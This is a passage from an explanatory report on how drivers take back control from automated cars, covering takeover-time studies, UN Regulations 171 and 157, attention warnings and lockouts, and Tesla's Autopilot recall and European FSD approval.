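Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. The longest average takeover time, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to act quickly from her motivation to do so. With time to spare, she may check the mirrors or adjust her seat before taking over. A short takeover time is therefore a doubtful goal for a designer. It can even be a sign of danger, because several studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered violently.

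All three methods showed that holding a device slows drivers' responses, probably because moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the signal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display instead.

Age had no consistent effect. Older people react more slowly in general, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

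Drivers take over faster with practice, which is a reason to distrust the averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A new owner's first takeover on a real motorway may well be slower than these averages.

### Why an average makes a poor deadline

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is an average of averages, so it doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took. It also leaves out some drivers who never responded, because they had no takeover time to record. Three or four seconds of warning may therefore not be enough for everyone.

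Takeover times are skewed: most are fairly short, but a few are very long. Take one group from the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who were reading when a non-urgent request came. Their mean was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.84 seconds. Suppose the times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times. The curve's spread is then σ = √ln(1 + (1.84/4.33)²) ≈ 0.41, and its median is 4.0 seconds. The share of drivers who miss a deadline of d seconds is

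1 − Φ(ln(d/4.0) / 0.41)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Deadline | Drivers who would miss it |
|---|---|
| 4.3 seconds (the mean) | 42 in 100 |
| 7 seconds | 8 in 100 |
| 10 seconds | 12 in 1,000 |
| 15 seconds | 6 in 10,000 |

If the deadline were set at the mean response time, two in five drivers would miss it. The UN regulation for Level 3 systems usually gives drivers at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself. Even with that deadline, drivers would respond too late in about 1,200 of every 100,000 takeovers. The calculation may overstate the misses, because some of these drivers could have responded faster under pressure. It may also understate them, because the curve includes only drivers who were awake and responded, not those who had fallen asleep.

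Eriksson and Stanton want designers to plan for the range of drivers instead of the average, and Eriksson's thesis notes that designers commonly plan for people between the 5th and 95th percentiles. That range is sensible for a car seat, because the people outside it are merely uncomfortable. A takeover deadline set at the 95th percentile would leave one driver in twenty still not in control, and the car would need a fallback however long the deadline was.

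Experimenters most often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues find recommended warning times from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because studies use different speeds and different measures of success. They propose giving each driver a warning that lasts her predicted takeover time plus a buffer for understanding the situation and manoeuvring. In the studies they compare, takeover time, which ends at the driver's first deliberate input, averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds.

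Liang and colleagues expect results to improve with longer warnings up to a point and then get worse, because a driver who receives a request very early may see nothing wrong, take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Their proposal also depends on predicting how long a particular driver will take to respond, and MEDIATOR faced the same difficulty.

### Showing drivers their options

A car that can no longer drive itself may still be able to detect whether the next lane is free. Stanton and colleagues tested whether showing this to drivers improves their choices. Their participants, aged 19 to 36, were approaching a vehicle moving at 58 km/h while travelling at 110 km/h, and a group of faster cars was coming up in the left lane. In half of the takeovers, the group was about 165 metres back, and the driver could safely change lanes ahead of it. In the other half, it was about 50 metres back,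 and the driver had to brake and let it pass.

The seat vibrated every time. Three of the four versions added an image that appeared to lie on the road ahead.

| Image | Correct choice, lane blocked | Correct choice, lane free | Unnecessary braking, lane free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 96% | 12% |
| A sphere around the slow vehicle | 79% | 87% | 33% |
| A green carpet on a free lane, or a red barrier beside a blocked one | 85% | 100% | 3% |
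| A green arrow to the left, or a red arrow pointing backwards | 84% | 100% | 7% |

When the lane was free, drivers changed lanes after 5.5 seconds with the carpet or the arrow, compared with 7.0 seconds without an image. The images affected this decision but did not significantly change how soon drivers had looked up or first moved the wheel.

The sphere seems to have made things worse, perhaps because drivers saw it as a danger sign and braked. Pointing out a problem helps little if the driver still doesn't know what she can do about it. The arrow recommends one action, as at step 4 of Sheridan's scale, whereas the carpet only shows whether the lane is open. The two worked about equally well, so telling drivers what to do added little once they could see their options.

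The evidence that the images prevent dangerous lane changes is weak. Each percentage is based on about 75 takeovers, so the rise from 77% to 85% is a difference of six takeovers, and the paper reports no significance test for it. Drivers shown a red barrier or arrow still pulled out in front of the faster cars about 15% of the time.

The images were also always correct. At one point in the blocked-lane scenario, drivers turned their heads less with the arrow than without an image, which may mean they checked the left lane less. If so, a wrong arrow could be worse than no arrow. Some drivers in Muslim and colleagues' simulator likewise approved overtaking without checking the mirror.

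### Early warnings and touch cues

Another approach is to give the request in stages, with an early signal to prepare the driver and a later one requiring her to take over. MEDIATOR used three signals in this way. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a peppermint scent as the early signal.

Participants sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving in a simulator, with no other task, before a beep told them to take over. In one version there was only the beep. In the second, an experimenter received an instruction to spray a scent as the beep sounded, and in the third, the instruction came three seconds before the beep. The plan was for 18 people to complete 54 takeovers, but technical problems left 33 usable.

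Participants reported noticing the scent in 8 of 13 takeovers when the spray was triggered with the beep, but in only 2 of 8 when it was triggered earlier. In a pilot test, people took about three seconds to smell the spray, so an "early" scent may have arrived with the beep or not at all. Each version also used different traffic scenarios. Wang and colleagues accept that the experiment cannot show which timing is best. It does show that designers have to measure when a signal as slow as a smell reaches the driver, rather than rely on the programmed delay.

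Zhang and colleagues' comparison offers better evidence for early notice, although it comes from few studies. Drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster. This gain is small compared with the differences between drivers, but an early warning could also give them time to understand the traffic, a benefit that response times do not measure.

Touch cues can keep a driver informed before any request to take over. In the doctoral thesis *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) tested vibrations that described the road and traffic to people playing the game Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car. Those who felt the vibrations answered more questions about the situation correctly, looked up fewer times, and played the game equally well. The experiment did not include a takeover, so it cannot show whether they would have driven better after one. Looking up less is convenient while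 the cues cover everything important, but a driver who relies on them may miss a hazard that has no cue.

### Waking a sleeping driver

Drivers are not allowed to sleep at Level 3, but they may nod off anyway, and MEDIATOR's "time to sleep" mode would let them sleep. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the car wakes a sleeping driver in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*.

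Twenty-four people aged 22 to 66 used a driving simulator on three evenings, each time after sleeping about four hours the night before. The car drove itself and reclined the seat, and they had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep. Then the seat rose, a red steering wheel appeared, and a voice told them to take over within 30 seconds. A warning tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five. This was a transition demand, and the car stopped if the driver did not press a button in time. For comparison, each person also took over once after listening to a podcast for five minutes.

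Electrodes on the scalp recorded how deeply people were sleeping. An earlier paper on the same drives, summarised by Tomzig and colleagues, found that the stage of sleep just before the alarm affected their driving afterwards more than the length of the nap, which had little influence. Takeover times rose most clearly after the lightest stage. After the two deeper stages, the increase was not statistically significant, but those drivers made more driving errors.

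A car that assessed drivers only by how quickly they pressed the button could miss those who were about to drive badly. It would need to detect the stage of sleep rather than how long they had slept, and in this study that required scalp electrodes and an expert to read the recordings.

In the 2025 analysis, drivers showed more of the slow brain waves typical of drowsiness after deeper sleep, yet their heart rates went up. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that the sudden demand was stressful. A system that relied on heart rate alone might therefore misclassify a groggy driver as alert.

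The researchers recommend not waking drivers from the deeper stages, or else giving them enough time to recover before they drive, though the study does not establish how much time they need. Under aviation guidelines, pilots should wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. The participants were short of sleep, which may have made waking harder than it would be for a rested driver. But they took over on a straight, empty road, and a real takeover could be much more demanding.

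### From simulators to real roads

Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so drivers may take a request less seriously than they would on a road. Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' comparison used a real car.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) repeated the simulator test of takeovers without time pressure, this time on two English motorways. Twelve drivers used a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, at up to 70 mph. They had no other task. An experimenter in the back seat triggered the same icons and voice messages as before, and a safety driver sat in front.

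| Takeovers | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 26 | 12 |
| Median | 4.6 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Shortest | 2.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Longest | 25.8 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The road drivers were about 1.5 seconds faster than those in the simulator, but some still took several times longer than the median. The greater risk on the road may explain part of the difference. The road drivers had also done extra training for insurance. They could take over with the brake or a stalk by the wheel, whereas those in the simulator had to find a button on a touchscreen.

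Eriksson and colleagues conclude that takeover times in a simulator differ from those on the road but follow the same pattern. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of times, but they sorted each set from shortest to longest before comparing them. Two sorted lists both rise, so they correlate strongly even if they have little else in common. The road test also had no reading condition, so it does not show whether reading delays a takeover on the road as it does in the simulator.

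The effect of practice has better support. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues observed 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco (*Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, 2023). A hidden human operator imitated the automation, and drivers were free to do other things while it was on. As in the simulator studies, drivers took over faster as they gained experience, and the automation had almost no after-effects on their manual driving.

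Company records contain many more real takeovers, but these are by test drivers, whose job is to watch the road. Liang and colleagues calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles. Test drivers' times are a poor guide to how long someone needs to put down a phone and drive. The two road studies used ordinary traffic and requests without urgency, so they do not show how well simulators predict takeovers in an emergency or by a driver who has just woken up.

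## Level 2 in practice: attention warnings, driver confirmation and lockouts

A Level 2 driver cannot wait for a request to take over, because she has been the driver all along.

In Europe and other countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules, the main text on these systems is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers "driver control assistance systems", which it treats as SAE Level 2. Such a system assists the driver but never replaces her, so she remains responsible whether it is on or off. She can physically take over the steering or brakes, but this is not a formal takeover because she was already responsible.

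A Level 2 system therefore has to keep the driver's attention on the road throughout, rather than regain it only when she needs to take over. It can warn her, slow the car, switch itself off or stay unavailable for a while. In its assessment of a Tesla system, the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) says that the system manages risk primarily through monitoring and intervention by the driver, who may need to take control before the car requests it.

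### Switching on, switching off and reaching a limit

Under Regulation 171, the system is off whenever the driver starts the car and stays off until she deliberately turns it on. It can become active only if she is in her seat with her belt fastened and the car can monitor her attention. She can switch it off at any time, and overriding its steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.

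When the driver switches the system off, the car must not automatically switch to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. It goes straight to Level 0, which prevents one kind of drop between levels that is easy to miss. The regulation allows a temporary drop to Level 1, when the system provides only steering or only speed control.

If the system detects that it has left the conditions it can handle, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a way she can control. If it detects the limit in advance, it must notify her with "appropriate lead time", for which the regulation gives no figure. The shift is enforced and doesn't need her approval. The system may be unable to detect some limits, and the manufacturer must document these and justify why the system is still safe.

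### The warning sequence

The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Her hands count as disengaged when they are off the wheel, and her eyes count as disengaged when her gaze or head turns away from everything relevant to driving. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away.

The original text of Regulation 171 sets these limits for speeds above 10 km/h. They are the latest times allowed, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away from the road. A manufacturer can warn the driver sooner or skip stages.

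| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request to put hands back or look up | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 15 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Alert telling her to drive without assistance | None | 13 seconds |
| Car starts its response to an unavailable driver | 25 seconds | 18 seconds |

If the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, the first request to put her hands on the wheel may come up to five seconds later. This can move the times in that column to 10, 20 and 30 seconds.

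If the commuter starts reading a message while driving at Level 2 on the motorway at 100 km/h, she could travel about 140 metres before the first warning and 500 metres before the car begins to stop. MEDIATOR's most elaborate test car was much stricter, with a distraction buffer that ran out after two seconds. A driver can also look away repeatedly for less than five seconds each time. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to have a strategy for this but leaves the details to them. A look back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds.

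The alert at 13 seconds resembles a transition demand, because the driver can respond to it only by taking unassisted control. But her inattention triggers it, rather than a limit of the automation. The alert gives full control to someone who has just spent 13 seconds looking elsewhere, but unassisted driving is better evidence that she is paying attention again than a glance or a hand on the wheel.

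None of these checks can detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges this in the regulation's introduction.

### If she never responds

If the driver is still disengaged at the end of the sequence, the car must stop safely by itself. On a motorway, a car that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to change lanes as it stops, towards a slower or emergency lane where that is safe.

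The car may then lock the driver out of the feature for some time. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to prevent reactivation until the driver restarts the car if she has shown prolonged inattention, "at least" when this has led to more than one of these automatic responses. A driver who fell asleep and woke up in a stopped car could therefore switch the system on again without necessarily breaking any limit in the regulation.

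### Manoeuvres the driver confirms and manoeuvres the system starts

Lane changes and turns at Level 2 do not change the level of automation, but like a suggested change of level, they raise the question of how the system should interpret a driver's silence. Regulation 171 distinguishes three kinds of these manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | How it starts | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | She commands it, without a prompt from the car | It does not happen |
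| Driver-confirmed | The car proposes it and she confirms | It does not happen |
| System-initiated | The car announces it | It goes ahead |

The second kind needs the driver's approval, and the third goes ahead unless she intervenes. The car must not start any of them while it is warning her to pay attention.

After the driver confirms a manoeuvre, the system must still check that the target lane is clear, that it can handle driving there and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. This is a sensible precaution, given that almost a third of the drivers who approved overtaking in Muslim and colleagues' simulator had not checked the mirror. The system must also have a justifiable reason for proposing a manoeuvre, which limits how often it can bother the driver.

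For system-initiated manoeuvres, the 2024 text requires the system to give drivers "sufficient notice to react" and, where possible, to inform them at least three seconds ahead. Drivers in the same simulator found six seconds too short to decide whether to cancel an overtaking manoeuvre. Drivers can override the car by steering or braking, but by then it may already be moving into the next lane.

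The driver is responsible for a manoeuvre whether she or the system starts it. The system must be designed to follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres it starts itself, but when the driver starts one, she has to make sure it follows those rules.

### Which version applies

The original regulation took effect on 22 September 2024. It left much of the section on system-initiated manoeuvres blank and reserved space for rules on hands-off driving. The first amendments, the 01 series, followed. By June 2026, according to Traficom, authorities could approve systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

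In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a second set of rules, the 02 series, which goes further. The rules allow manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on on all other roads, including city streets, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but was concerned that the systems might come too close to automated driving, according to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

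The working party sent the 02 series for a vote in June 2026. Countries have six months after a yes vote to object to an amendment, so the series could not have been in force by early December even if it had been approved. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists an April proposal to extend the 01 series, under which cars could go without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

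ETSC objects that drivers become less attentive as a system becomes more capable, and that a driver looking at the road may still not be ready to act. The objection also applies to hands-on systems, but removing the hands check gives the car less information about the driver.

### The recall of Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known case of a regulator deciding that a Level 2 system did too little to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had investigated the system for more than two years and thought its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

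The remedy was a wireless software update. It made visual alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers switched on the steering feature. It also introduced suspensions. If a driver ignored several warnings, Autopilot switched off for the rest of the trip, and after five of these forced switch-offs the driver could not use it for a week. Switching it off manually did not count toward the five.

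NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and it described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. On the same day, it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had also crashed. NHTSA noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it.

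These crashes don't show that the update failed to reduce misuse. Showing that would require comparing crash rates before and after the update, with similar drivers on similar roads.

### Supervised Full Self-Driving in the United States

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can also handle city streets and junctions, but it is still Level 2 because the driver must supervise it throughout. Tesla did not need prior approval to sell it in the US, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. In a 2026 letter to European ministers, ETSC described two open federal investigations into the US version, one about running red lights and another about failing to warn the driver.

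An NBC News investigation found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). California had also issued 13 citations. Tesla's cars track the driver's eyes, head movements and steering, but some owners have found ways to defeat the monitoring. The videos can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people choose what to film and post.

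Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi responded by asking federal officials whether the monitoring works. He also objected to a prompt that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. The prompt suggests a handover much like those in MEDIATOR, except that a driver who accepts it still has to watch the road. With less to do, she may get sleepier. The prompt could help a slightly tired driver who is close to home, but it is a poor option for one who needs sleep.

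### Supervised Full Self-Driving in Europe

In Europe, Tesla first needed approval, which the Dutch vehicle authority RDW granted on 10 April 2026, initially for the Netherlands only. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep them available to take it immediately. Inattentive drivers get signals that require them to show they are paying attention, and they temporarily lose access to the system if the inattention continues. Dutch drivers must also pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on, according to Popa.

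The system does not fully comply with existing rules, so the RDW used a procedure for new technology that requires at least an equivalent level of safety. Among the departures Traficom lists are that the driver doesn't have to take part physically on any kind of road, and that the car may adapt its speed to other traffic when the speed limit is uncertain.

Traficom accepts that the system often makes safer decisions than a human and can react faster, but it has doubts about the driver. Tesla warns in its manual that the car may suddenly make mistakes, and a driver whose hands are in her lap must then find the steering wheel, which may be turning, while watching the traffic. In Stanton and colleagues' simulator, drivers took a median of 2.1 seconds to get a hand on the wheel, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels about 75 metres. They had been playing a game, so an attentive driver would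 probably be faster.

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, has become more modest in its claims about safety. When it approved the system, it called it safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict monitoring of the driver. In June, the RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* called it "at least as safe". The RDW had run more than 1,000 tests, and it reported that nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents". That is reassuring about frequent failures, but it is too little driving to show much about fatal ones. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so about 0.1 deaths would be expected on average over the same distance of ordinary driving.

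Tesla made several changes after objections from France, Germany and other countries. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the Dutch authority approved a lower cap on how far the car can exceed the speed limit. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Jakobi adds in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that attention warnings come earlier, the speed margin resets to zero at every start, and drivers must hold the wheel when travelling above 130 km/h. The 2024 text of Regulation 171 forbids a default margin above the limit, so the reset brings the system closer to the ordinary rules.

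By early December, twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval. The member states were due to vote on 15 December on allowing the system across the EU. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France planned to vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026), and Germany's transport minister had backed approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

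### From hands-off to hands-on

Ford's BlueCruise has two modes within Level 2. On motorways that Ford has mapped and selected, the driver can take her hands off the wheel while a camera checks that she is watching the road. When the car leaves such a stretch, it prompts her to hold the wheel but keeps steering and controlling the speed. Elsewhere, lane centring works only with her hands on the wheel.

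This step changes how quickly the driver can act, but not the SAE level or her responsibility. It is gentler than a drop to Level 0 because the car keeps helping while she puts her hands on the wheel. Like the drop from Level 3 to Level 2, it is easy to miss. But a car with hand sensors can detect whether she has complied, whereas no sensor can confirm that a driver has started supervising, as the drop to Level 2 requires. Tesla's European cars now have a similar step at 130 km/h, but speed triggers it instead of the map.

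General Motors also limits its hands-free system, Super Cruise, to particular roads. *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, described Super Cruise as the only system at the time that used satellite navigation to do this. Neither Tesla's European approval nor its US system restricts hands-off driving to selected motorways in this way.

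### How good the safeguards are

The insurance institute recommended a stricter sequence than Regulation 171 later required:

1. a brief visual reminder
2. a more urgent visual reminder with a sound or a vibration
3. visual, audible and physical alerts together
4. the same alerts with short pulses of the brakes
5. hazard lights and a gradual stop, followed by a lockout for the rest of the drive

A single stop would trigger the lockout, as would reaching a maximum number of reminders. The institute also advised against lane changes without the driver's input, whereas the UN rules have moved towards allowing them.

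In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial driving automation systems (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). None was rated good. Teammate on the Lexus LS was rated acceptable, two systems were rated marginal and eleven were rated poor. Torque News' *IIHS warning 7 cars failing its new automated driving test* lists the GMC Sierra with General Motors' Super Cruise as marginal, and the Ford Mustang Mach-E and Tesla Model 3 as poor.

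A hands-free system from General Motors did better than many systems that require hands on the wheel, while Ford's hands-free car did badly. The ratings also cover attention reminders and emergency procedures, not just whether the driver holds the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* requires a good system to monitor both gaze and hands. The ratings measure design and do not show that drivers of better-rated cars crash less. They also predate software updates, including Tesla's changes for Europe.

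### Whether warnings change behaviour

Drivers do respond to attention warnings. In 2024 the institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. The drivers received nearly 4,000 attention reminders over some 12,000 miles. After the first week, the reminders escalated nearly two thirds less often, because the drivers had learned to respond in time.

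But the system in that study accepted a small movement of the steering wheel as a response, so the drivers may have learned to nudge the wheel rather than watch the road. The researchers thought better safeguards were needed to turn the changed behaviour into real attention. MEDIATOR's first Swedish study is more encouraging because it measured distraction directly and found less of it with the full interface, though it could not isolate the effect of the warnings.

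Evidence about lockouts is scarcer. Tesla introduced suspensions together with other changes to Autopilot, so even a clear fall in misuse after the recall would not show that the suspensions caused it.

### The case for and against lockouts

The case for a lockout is that warnings alone give the driver little reason to change her behavior. She can look at her phone until the car beeps, touch the wheel and go back to her phone. If enough warnings lead to the loss of a feature she likes or has paid for, she has a reason to keep watching the road. A lockout also stops the car from offering Level 2 to someone who has shown that she isn't supervising it.

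The argument against lockouts is that the drivers who lose the feature are often the ones driving worst. A driver who has missed three warnings because she is exhausted won't become alert when lane centring switches off, and she will then have to steer as well. The threat of a lockout can also backfire, because someone who wants to answer a message could switch the system off first to avoid the penalty, then type while driving manually.

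This objection is strongest when the feature switches off while the car is moving. The insurance institute points out that if the driver is incapacitated, neither the driver nor the system is then steering. The institute's sequence avoids this by stopping the car before the lockout begins. Regulation 171 also requires a stop if the driver is unresponsive, and it restricts only later activation.

The objection is weaker for the rest of the trip. The institute finds no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, so losing it may mostly reduce the driver's comfort. Regulation 171 also requires these cars to have automatic emergency braking, which is separate from the lost assistance. A lockout after a stop seems reasonable for a driver who is only careless. An exhausted driver would still be exhausted on the way home, so it would make more sense to combine the lockout with a strong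 recommendation to rest.

A week's suspension serves only as a deterrent, because the driver may be fit to drive again by the next morning. It can also affect other people who use the same car. The lockout in Regulation 171 is easier to justify as a response to the driver's state, but it is a weak deterrent for drivers who know that restarting the car ends it.

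## Level 3 in practice: UN Regulation 157 and Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Unlike a Level 2 car, which has to keep its driver watching the road, a Level 3 car lets her look away, so it must be able to get her to take over in time and cope if she doesn't respond. The main international rules for this are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems do all the driving on a motorway once the driver has switched them on. The best-known example is Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz sold in Germany and two US states until it dropped the system from its updated cars in 2026.

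### Speeds and roads

The first version of Regulation 157 took effect on 22 January 2021 and allowed these systems to drive at up to 60 km/h, so in practice they worked only in traffic jams. In June 2022 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The amendment took effect on 4 January 2023. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

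A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can try to reach the hard shoulder. Slower systems may stop in their lane. At any speed, the driver can activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane keeping systems that authorities have approved under the UN's newer, general regulation on automated driving.

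### Switching on and staying available

The system is off whenever the car starts and stays off until the driver deliberately turns it on. The car must first confirm that she is in her seat, belted and available to take over, that the system has passed its self-check, and that the road and weather are suitable. A recorder that logs changes of control must also be working.

While the system is driving, the driver can read or watch a film, but the car must keep checking that the driver could take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds. These signs can include blinking, deliberate head or body movements, and use of a control that only the driver can reach, none of which requires watching the road.

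If the car can't find two signs that the driver is available to take over, it must warn the driver immediately. If the driver hasn't responded properly after 15 seconds, the car must begin a transition demand.

Suppose the commuter falls asleep just after the car has confirmed that she is available. With the longest intervals the regulation permits, the car could take 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable and warn her for another 15. It must then normally give her at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop. That adds up to 55 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels almost 2 km. The automation keeps driving throughout, so the delay is dangerous mainly if something happens that it can't handle.

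### What triggers a transition demand

UN Regulation 157 distinguishes planned events, which are known in advance, from unplanned ones, which are likely to happen at some point but can't be predicted by the system for a particular trip.

| Trigger | When the demand must begin |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as the motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds |
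| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry | When the system detects it |
| Failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately |
| Driver leaves her seat for more than one second, or unbuckles her belt | Immediately |
| Driver seems unavailable | After 15 seconds of warning at the latest |
| Driver brakes, accelerates or uses the indicator without switching the system off | When she does so |

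The car has to deal with an imminent collision alone, so such a collision isn't on the list. The regulation defines it as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent. The system must then brake as hard as necessary, or steer around the obstacle if that is at least as safe, and it continues to drive afterwards. This is the division of work that Wendling described for Level 3.

### The timeline

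A transition demand starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. The car's screens must then stop showing films, games or anything else unrelated to driving. This requirement doesn't extend to the driver's phone, but holding a device was among the factors that delayed drivers most in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of takeover experiments.

The timeline below compares a driver who takes over after six seconds with one who never responds. Six seconds is about the median for drivers who had been reading in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study. The timeline assumes that the car keeps its speed during the demand, begins stopping as early as the rules normally allow, and brakes at 4 m/s², the hardest braking it should normally aim for.

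| Time | Driver who responds | Driver who does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The demand begins, and the car's screens stop showing other content | The same |
| By 4 seconds | The demand gets stronger and includes vibration | The same |
| 6 seconds | She holds the wheel and looks at the road, and the system switches off | The car keeps driving and warning her |
| 10 seconds | She is driving by hand | The minimal risk manoeuvre begins, with hazard lights on and a more urgent signal |
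| 14 seconds | She is driving by hand | The car has stopped, if it was travelling at 60 km/h |
| 19 seconds | She is driving by hand | The car has stopped, if it was travelling at 130 km/h |

The ten seconds are a minimum, and the regulation sets no general maximum. The car may slow down during this period but must not stop unless the situation requires it, for instance if a vehicle is blocking the lane. After a severe failure, such as the loss of the brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately.

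The driver can still take over while the car is stopping. Once it has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until restarting the engine. A single unanswered demand to take over triggers this lockout, whereas at Level 2, Regulation 171 requires a lockout only after the system has responded automatically to an inattentive driver more than once.

Distance is speed multiplied by time, and braking distance is v² / 2a, where v is the speed in metres per second and a is the deceleration. This gives the following distances:

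| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 seconds, before the demand has to get stronger | 67 m | 144 m |
| Whole 10 seconds of notice | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total from the start of the demand to standstill | 201 m | 524 m |
| Shortest permitted range of the forward sensors | 46 m | 150 m |

A car at 130 km/h must therefore start the demand at least half a kilometre before a planned exit, and earlier if it brakes more gently. A map or navigation route can easily give that much warning.

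The sensors may not detect an obstacle ten seconds before the car would reach it. A car at 130 km/h would reach an obstacle first detected 150 metres ahead in about four seconds, and a car at 60 km/h would reach one detected 46 metres ahead in less than three. Ten seconds is too long to wait for the driver to take over in these cases, so the regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system operates. The demand to take over helps only if the system can still handle the situation until the driver responds.

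### Taking back control

The regulation gives the driver no way to decline or postpone a transition demand. The demand ends only when the driver has taken over or the car has begun to stop. MEDIATOR's designers planned for the system to negotiate with a driver who refused a recommendation, but this would make little sense for a transition demand, because the automation may be unable to continue.

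The driver can switch the system off in four ways:

- by steering firmly enough while holding the wheel
- by braking or accelerating firmly enough while holding the wheel
- by using the off switch, which must be hard to press by accident, while she is in control of the steering
- by taking hold of the wheel during a demand or a minimal risk manoeuvre, if the car confirms that she is attentive

For the last of these, the driver counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking at the rear-view mirrors, or has her head turned mainly towards the driving task. This protects against a driver who grabs the wheel by reflex before she has looked up. The regulation sets no minimum time for looking. The manufacturer defines the criteria and has to justify them to the technical service that tests the car.

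Braking alone doesn't switch the system off. If a driver brakes without holding the wheel, perhaps because a lorry is too close, the car slows down more than it otherwise would have, but the system keeps steering and begins a transition demand. This rule prevents the driver from switching off the automated steering by braking when nobody is holding the wheel.

The regulation's introduction says that the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules are more restrictive. The car may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. For example, the system can resist if the driver wakes with a start and pulls the wheel towards a car beside her. This narrow exception to the human's final authority is sensible when the car is right about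 the danger.

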